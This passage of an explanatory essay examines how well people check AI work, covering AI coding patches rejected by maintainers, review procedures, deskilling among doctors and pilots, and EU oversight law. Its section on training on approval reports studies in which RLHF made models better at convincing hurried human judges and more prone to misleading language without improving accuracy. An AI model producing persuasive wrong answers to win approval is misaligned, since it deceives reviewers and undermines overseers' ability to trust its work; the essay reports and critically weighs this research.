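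Maintainers are inconsistent too. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but The Decoder points out that many were about patches that didn't fix the underlying problem.

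An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), looked more closely at a few patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those still didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time maintainers had taken to do such tasks from scratch.

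Both comparisons gave the agents a single attempt without feedback, whereas a human contributor can respond to criticism. The newest model in either was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tested newer models in June. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks and defined which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of those faults scored zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Models released since then may do better, but the scores suggest that the gap between working code and acceptable code didn't close in 2025.

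A failed test doesn't prove that code is wrong. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can reject correct solutions because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

### Wrong premises and omissions

One FrontierCode task shows how work can be correct and still rest on a bad assumption. A program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wanted all of them to go through one new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The patch relies on the function never changing, but a good reason to have one function was to make such changes easy.

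Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent why emergency patients wait so long, and the agent analyzes the time between registration and the first meeting with a doctor. Every calculation could be right, but if patients spend an hour in line before they register, the analysis leaves out part of the wait the hospital asked about.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to look at. In METR's 2025 comparison, all four of the patches that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. These omissions didn't affect how the code ran, but they would make it harder for the next person to change.

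### Why reviewers miss them

Poor human work often looks poor. A student who hasn't read a book, for example, tends to write vaguely about it and misspell the characters' names. AI systems write equally well whether or not they are right, so reviewers lose these signs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking combine to hide errors. Experts can miss them too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the editors of a higher education journal coauthored an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

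People also overlook things they rarely see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target, much as airport staff search baggage scans for knives. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Reading a report is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. If the effect does, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves and errors become rarer. Her review would then become harmful sooner than in the break-even calculations, which use a constant share.

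A warning doesn't seem to be enough to make people catch subtle errors. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), people who knew that AI might have altered some of the doctors' notes they were reading still accepted 64.1% of the altered notes as genuine, though these were deliberate forgeries rather than ordinary AI mistakes.

### Training on approval

Training methods may make AI systems' errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, the training rewards a persuasive wrong answer as much as a right one.

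In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and other researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a story or written a working program. They concluded that RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

Later work has weakened this evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards couldn't see the story at all. When the critics repeated the training with this setup, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, similar training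 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critics repeated only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

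The size of the effect in commercial systems remains uncertain, but the faulty experiment suggests when to expect it. The model learned to be persuasive when a judge without the story rewarded it, and accurate when the judge could read the story. A manager who rates reports without opening their sources gives the same kind of feedback as the judge without the story.

### Procedures for checking

Several procedures can reveal errors that careful reading doesn't. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. It shows which errors people missed when they didn't use these procedures, but little about how much the procedures improve review.

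A reviewer who reads a fluent report first may end up judging it by the report's own standard. She can avoid this by writing down beforehand what the work has to show and which faults would make her reject it. The maintainers who wrote the FrontierCode tasks also tested their criteria. They used deliberately bad code to find where the criteria were too loose, and good code that differed from the expected solution to find where they were too strict. They spent more than 40 hours on each task. For a single report, a reviewer can spend ten minutes imagining the worst report that would still meet her criteria.

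Reviewers can find some errors by estimating the answer independently. Suppose an AI-written plan says that a city of 500,000 people needs 2,000 additional primary school teachers. If 8% of the residents are of primary school age, the city has 40,000 pupils. In classes of 25, they need about 1,600 teachers in total, so the plan can't be right. An estimate like this catches errors of scale but will miss an error of 10%. Reviewers use it to decide which figures to look into.

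To trace a claim to its source, a reviewer needs to check whether the source exists, whether it says what the report claims, and whether that supports the conclusion. Crawford's books fail the first check. Carney's article exists, so a reviewer who checked only for existence would have passed it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. Comparing sources this way is better than nothing, but it isn't the same as tracing a claim, since two websites can repeat the same mistake.

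People can find subtle errors by testing edge cases, because errors often appear at the limits of what a rule or program has to handle. One of METR's 2025 tasks was a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. The maintainers' 26 tests covered cases such as an empty text, an end point beyond the end of the text, and emojis that the computer stores as several characters. Similar tests for a pricing rule would include an order of zero items, the largest possible order, and orders just above and below each discount threshold.

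When an agent writes its own tests, a reviewer can run them on the old, broken code, as FrontierCode's grading software does. The tests should fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair can't show that the repair worked.

To notice that something is missing, a reviewer needs a list of what a complete piece of work contains, and that list has to come from outside the document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text, and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. Every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A reviewer with a checklist would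 see at once that the statement was absent.

**Sampling deeply.** If a share r of a report's claims are wrong, and a reviewer picks k claims at random and checks each one thoroughly, the chance that she finds at least one error is about

1 − (1 − r)^k.

Suppose 6 of the 60 claims in a report are wrong. A reviewer who checks 10 claims chosen at random will find an error about two-thirds of the time. If she instead skims all 60 and has a 5% chance of noticing each error, her chance of finding any is only 26%. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks the claims that look suspicious will tend to pass over the subtle errors.

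Checking a random sample usually exposes careless work but often misses a single mistake. In one article that Topaz's team examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake, so looking up three at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one of the 30 had been fake, the chance would have been 10%. Software can easily look up every reference, so the reviewer's own sample is more useful for checking whether the sources support the claims.

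### A worked example

In this invented case, a clinic manager has to decide whether to keep paying for text-message reminders. An AI agent with access to the clinic's monthly totals writes the following analysis, which contains one planted error:

> The clinic began sending text reminders on March 1. Patients missed 200 of 1,000 appointments in February and 120 of 1,000 in March, a fall of 40%. A missed appointment costs the clinic $50, so the reminders saved $4,000 in March. The messages cost $500. The clinic should continue to send them.

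The arithmetic is correct and the recommendation follows from it, but the analysis meets only one of the three requirements the manager wrote down before reading it. It shows that the savings exceed the cost of the messages, but doesn't address whether missed appointments were counted the same way in both months or whether anything else changed in March.

She had also estimated that there would be about 120 missed appointments a month, because receptionists usually tell her that about six patients a day fail to turn up, and the clinic is open about 20 days a month. The March figure fits that estimate, but the February figure is 80 above it, which is odd because February is supposed to be the normal month.

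Next she looks at patients who received no reminders because they have no mobile phone number on file. The reminders should have had no effect on them, but their missed appointments also fell, from 20 to 13. Although these numbers are small, the drop gives her a reason to look at the records behind the totals.

She picks 20 of February's 200 missed appointments at random and reads each entry in the booking system. In seven, the patient had called that morning to cancel. She then reads 20 entries from March and finds no cancellations. A receptionist explains that the clinic switched to new booking software on March 1, and the new software lists same-day cancellations separately. The planted error is that "missed" includes same-day cancellations only in February.

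A full count shows that 72 of February's 200 missed appointments were same-day cancellations, and that there were another 72 in March. The manager can now compare like with like:

| What counts as missed | February | March | Fall | Saving at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's analysis (definition changes) | 200 | 120 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Patients who didn't turn up | 128 | 120 | 8 | $400 |
| The same plus same-day cancellations | 200 | 192 | 8 | $400 |

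By either consistent definition, the reminders saved less than the $500 they cost. But a change of 8 in 1,000 appointments could easily be due to chance, so the manager can't conclude from these figures that reminders are useless. She could send them to a randomly chosen half of her patients for a few months and compare the two halves.

She still can't tell whether a missed appointment costs $50. That depends on how often another patient takes the empty slot and on which of the clinic's costs continue regardless. She asks the accountant and treats the figure as unchecked until he answers.

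### How far AI critics help

A second AI system could have read the clinic's analysis and asked how it defined a missed appointment, but it would have needed access to the booking records or the receptionist to find out about the new software.

AI critics are useful and cheap when the evidence of an error is in the document. In Litvak's experiment, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Rerunning the same model turned up no additional errors, but combining different systems brought the total to 93. A commercial tool that cost about $50 a paper found only 57, but it caught the most errors that no other system found.

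The systems still tended to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven systems or settings on Litvak's leaderboard. If the misses had been independent of one another, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and probably none would have escaped them all. Kohli found a similar overlap among AI judges.

The critics also create work for reviewers. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong. Many that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but he reports that false alarms are a known problem. He also used another AI system to decide which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of its decisions by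 hand.

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI systems make in practice. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI reviewers struggled to find contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. People who read 50 of these contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding text, so some should have been easier to notice than natural mistakes. An AI critic is therefore worth running before a person reads the work, but a report of no errors is weak evidence that the work is sound, and especially weak evidence that nothing is missing.

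### When checking needs domain knowledge

Some of these procedures need little knowledge of the subject. Anyone can look up a reference, draw a random sample or ask how a report defines its terms. But making estimates, thinking of edge cases and listing what should be there depend heavily on experience with similar work. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted a statistical step that every meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) requires, and a reader who has never done a meta-analysis wouldn't know to look for it.

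*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a very small test in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification without being told that it contained three planted errors. All three readers noticed an ethical problem with how the software would monitor people, but only the programmer noticed a security hole that would let an attacker insert commands into the database. None of them clearly identified a contradiction about whether the system would process data immediately or in batches, though the programmer raised a related concern. Three people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result fits the idea that finding technical errors takes technical knowledge.

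A reviewer can find the limits of her knowledge by writing down, for each claim the decision depends on, what she would expect to see if the claim were false and where she would look. If she can't do this, she can't check the claim, however clear it seems, and she should pass it to someone who can or record that nobody has checked it. The psychologists didn't comment on the section with the security hole, so a colleague reading their review couldn't have known whether they had found that section sound or had been unable to judge it. A useful review therefore also lists the parts the reviewer didn't check.

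## Whether people keep the skill to check work they no longer do

People mostly learn which errors to look for by doing the work. If AI does the work, they may forget what they knew or never learn it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and aircraft. She argued that a more advanced automatic system may depend more on its human operator, even though automation takes away the practice the operator needs.

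### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over usually means dealing with a fault, which requires more skill than routine operation, but skill fades without use. A practiced operator brings a chemical process to a new level smoothly, while one who has only watched it for a year may overshoot and make it swing above and below the target. She then can't easily tell whether the fault or her own handling is causing the swings.

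Operators' knowledge of how the plant works also fades, and they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't. Watching an automated system is poor practice for running it, because even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

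In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would lack. Similarly, most programmers who now review agents' code learned by writing code themselves.

Even a moderate loss of skill can make review useless. In the earlier example, the system was right 90% of the time, and a reviewer raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by correcting 40% of its errors, even though she also changed some right answers to wrong ones. If she corrects only 25% of the errors because she is out of practice, and still spoils as many right answers, her review lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

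### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and not using it

Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. A translator who hasn't translated a contract in ten years may have lost the ability to spot a mistranslated clause, and a graduate who has only ever edited machine translations may never have had it. Deskilling is easy to confuse with a lack of effort, which is the problem when a translator could spot the mistake but skims the text because the software is usually right.

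All three may miss the same clause, but they need different remedies. Practice may be enough for the translator who is out of practice, while the graduate needs training. The one who skims needs a reason to pay attention, such as payment and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, these made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors averaged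 almost 28 years' experience.

The study compares examinations done without AI before and after the AI system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

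Other changes may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Centers that had started with the highest detection rates saw the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been partly luck. Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of the fall. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

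The examinations with AI are another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% rate before AI was introduced. Either AI didn't make up for a loss of skill, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had lowered detection with and without it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

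| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group did about as well after AI as before it. They might have improved over those months anyway, which could hide a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss close to the Polish one.

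The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Three months also seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which would mean the Polish doctors still had the skill but were using less of it.

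### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills 16 airline pilots had kept by having them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

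Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on mental tasks such as noticing a failed instrument. This suggests that people can keep some skills by closely following what the machine does. But the researchers had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, so they couldn't show that automation caused the weaknesses. Reviewing an AI-written report is more like noticing a failed instrument than steering, so the weaknesses on mental tasks are the more worrying result for reviewers.

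### Learning with AI

People who are new to a task may fail to acquire the skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI.

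The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who coded by hand ran into more errors, and Anthropic, which published the research, suspects that fixing those errors taught them how to debug.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

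Other trials have measured how well people perform without AI after using it, some of them after a delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant instead raised scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Participants who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later performance without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

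Fan concludes that AI can help or harm learning, and that nobody knows its overall effect. AI companies can see millions of conversations but not what users can later do alone. Researchers can test that, but only on small groups. An online learning platform with built-in tests provides partial evidence at a larger scale. After ChatGPT appeared, the platform's students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

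### The supply of experienced reviewers

Employers may also stop hiring the people who would have learned to check AI's work. Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI increases the need for people who can judge its work but may remove the junior jobs where they would learn to do so.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, and 50 retire each year after 20 years at that level. It takes eight years to become senior, and one junior in four gets that far, so employers need to hire 200 juniors a year. If they cut this to 100, the number of senior reviewers doesn't change for eight years. Then only 25 people a year replace the 50 who retire, and ten years later 750 are left. If employers notice then and go back to hiring 200 juniors a year, the number of senior reviewers will still fall for another eight years, to 550.

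None of this is a problem if AI also halves the need for senior reviewers. If checking becomes more valuable instead, higher pay should encourage training, but an employer who trains a junior bears the cost and may lose her to a rival that paid nothing for her training.

Employment data fit the first part of this story. Rousse and Scapini cite studies in which junior hiring slowed in work exposed to AI, while senior employment remained relatively stable. In an August 2026 update to one of these studies, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Researchers still disagree about the cause, since firms also hire fewer juniors when business is slow or after hiring too many.

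Such data also measure jobs rather than skills. A junior who keeps her job may learn little if an agent does the work that would have taught her, and one who lost hers may have been learning little anyway if she spent most of the day formatting slides. In the example, the number of senior reviewers alone would not reveal a problem for eight years.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Many adults would struggle with long division, but calculators almost never divide wrongly, so nobody needs to check their division. People do still press the wrong keys, and a rough estimate can be enough to catch the mistake. A shopkeeper who types 480 × 21 instead of 48 × 21 gets 10,080, and she only needs to know that the answer should be near 50 × 20, or 1,000, to notice the error.

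AI agents are much less reliable than calculators, so this reply works for them only if a reviewer can recognize a wrong result without being able to do the work herself. Sometimes she can. Rousse and Scapini describe an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya. She had three months to build a revenue reporting system in software she had never used. She couldn't have written the code that ChatGPT produced, but she compared its results with her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She noticed when the code returned figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for.

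Maya could do this because she had worked in restaurant accounting for fifteen years and had reports that didn't depend on the AI. A successor without that experience or those reports would find it harder. Comparing totals also would not reveal a fault that leaves them unchanged, such as a setting that lets every employee see confidential figures.

In other work, recognizing an error takes much the same skill as doing the job. To notice an adenoma that the AI failed to mark, a doctor has to be able to find adenomas herself. Shen and Tamkin's quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. It gave less weight to remembering the exact form of commands, which may become as unnecessary as doing long division by hand. The engineers who used AI therefore did worse on skills that reviewers still need.

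The trials described here measured how well people work without AI, which isn't quite the same as how well they check its work. A more direct test would train one group to do a job and another only to check it, then have both check the same flawed work.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

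Practice without AI may not be enough to keep the skill, though. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma rarely finds out. A hospital could provide this feedback by running the AI on a recording of the examination right afterward and showing the doctor anything it marked that she hadn't.

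It would have to do this while the patient was still there, because practicing without AI can harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, the share of examinations in which the less experienced doctors found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than before it. If AI caused the whole increase, seven or eight more patients would go home with an undetected polyp for every 100 practice examinations done without it.

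Simulators avoid that risk. Bainbridge notes that a crude one can teach a process's basic behavior, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, and learning to recognize known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. For people who review AI, Rousse and Scapini propose shared libraries of past AI failures, which could serve a similar purpose.

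Google DeepMind's researchers propose that AI systems give people some tasks the systems could do themselves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. The proposal is untested, and its value depends on which tasks people get. If an office handles 10,000 tasks a month, gives its staff 2% of them at random, and one task in 100 is difficult, the whole staff gets about two difficult tasks a month, so the system would need to pick out harder ones. If people finish a task before they see the system's answer, each disagreement can also reveal an error in the system.

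AI tutoring has the best experimental support, at least for people who are still learning. In a trial with about 1,000 high school students that Fan describes, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In another trial, 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation.

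Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

Rousse and Scapini propose combining AI with a human mentor. A novice accountant would do some, but not all, reconciliations by hand. She would then compare AI output with known examples and work out why the AI failed, while the mentor explained what made an answer good or bad.

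Such training takes time that employers may not give. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Of the 24 AI users whose approach the researchers classified, 12 fell into groups that relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and those groups averaged below 40% on the quiz.

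## Whether a legal right to a human decision secures human judgment

The law can make an organization keep a person in a decision even when it would rather save the time. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, but neither law can make the person think about the case.

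### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is an example. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, but the human looks at the decision only after it is made, and only if she asks.

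The word "solely" leaves a gap. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank clerk signs the refusal, the agency can argue that it decided nothing, and the bank can argue that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

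The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score is too low, so the CJEU treated the score as the decision. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would escape the rules by claiming that it had only prepared a decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

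The ruling makes it harder to get around the law by employing a clerk who always agrees with the score, but the judges didn't say how often the clerk has to disagree. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores and 800 of them would fail to repay. If the bank refuses them all, the score has determined every outcome. If the clerk approves 100 of them at random, the bank depends less on the score, but about 80 of those loans won't be repaid and nobody has considered any applicant's circumstances.

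### What the AI Act adds

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software for hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

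This improves on a limit on "solely" automated decisions because it describes what the person making the decision needs. But it mostly concerns what she is able to do. A hospital can give a doctor a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and she can still accept every output without assessing it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms 60% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 36%. The second check adds little if both people are misjudging the same blurry photograph. It also causes more true matches to be rejected, about 6% if each checker independently rejects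 3%.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

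Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this indefinite exemption. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, puts their deadline in August 2030.

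The same regulation also weakened a duty that affects reviewers' competence. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Who takes the blame

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm because promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt systems nobody should be using.

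Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments on how well reviewers correct machines, but some comes from public agencies. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to trust risk scores too little, jailing defendants whose scores came with a recommendation to release them. They were also often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. But staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by the agency's program.

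Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies that produced the system blamed its operators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to put such a system into use.

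Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times quotes her 2019 comparison with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails as a whole, the person nearest to it may bear the moral and legal responsibility. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and its builders while the operator takes the blame.

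How well the term fits depends on what the operator could have noticed. A detective who knows that 96 matches in 100 are wrong should treat each one as a weak lead, and he deserves some blame if he makes an arrest without other evidence. If his superiors let him believe that the system was reliable, much more of the blame belongs to them. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision doesn't distinguish between these cases.

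Green's claim that oversight rules legitimize bad systems is harder to establish than his claim about reviewers. It holds only if an agency would hesitate, or the public would object, without the promise of oversight. If an agency would have bought the system anyway, dropping the rule would only remove a weak protection. Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works, rather than drop it and leave the algorithm to decide.

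### Requiring proof that oversight works

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions must first justify this in writing by showing that the algorithm is trustworthy, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before use.

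Suppose a benefits agency takes 2,500 old cases in which it now knows the right answer, and its program gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers who spend half an hour on each case correct 90 of the errors but change 46 right decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 156 errors, fewer than the program made alone. With five minutes per case, the same reviewers correct only 30 errors and still change 46 right decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 216, more than the program made alone. The agency therefore has to test reviewers under the workload they will have. It also shouldn't add errors to the test cases to get results faster, because people may find a larger share of errors when errors are common.

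At half an hour per case, such a test takes 1,250 hours of staff time. It also requires agreement on which old decisions were wrong, which is easier to reach for a miscalculated benefit than for an asylum claim that depended on whether the applicant was believable. And it measures only whether people improve the decisions. Green points out that even perfect oversight wouldn't make an unjust use of an algorithm just, and might make that use harder to oppose.

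A test like this is still better evidence than the rate at which reviewers disagree with the algorithm. Green reports that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a good reviewer of an accurate system will rarely have reason to disagree, and a quota for disagreement would push reviewers to overrule correct decisions.

### Courts and arbitration

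Judges are a favorable case for human oversight, since they have legal training, independence and the power to reject a tool's recommendation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It also required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

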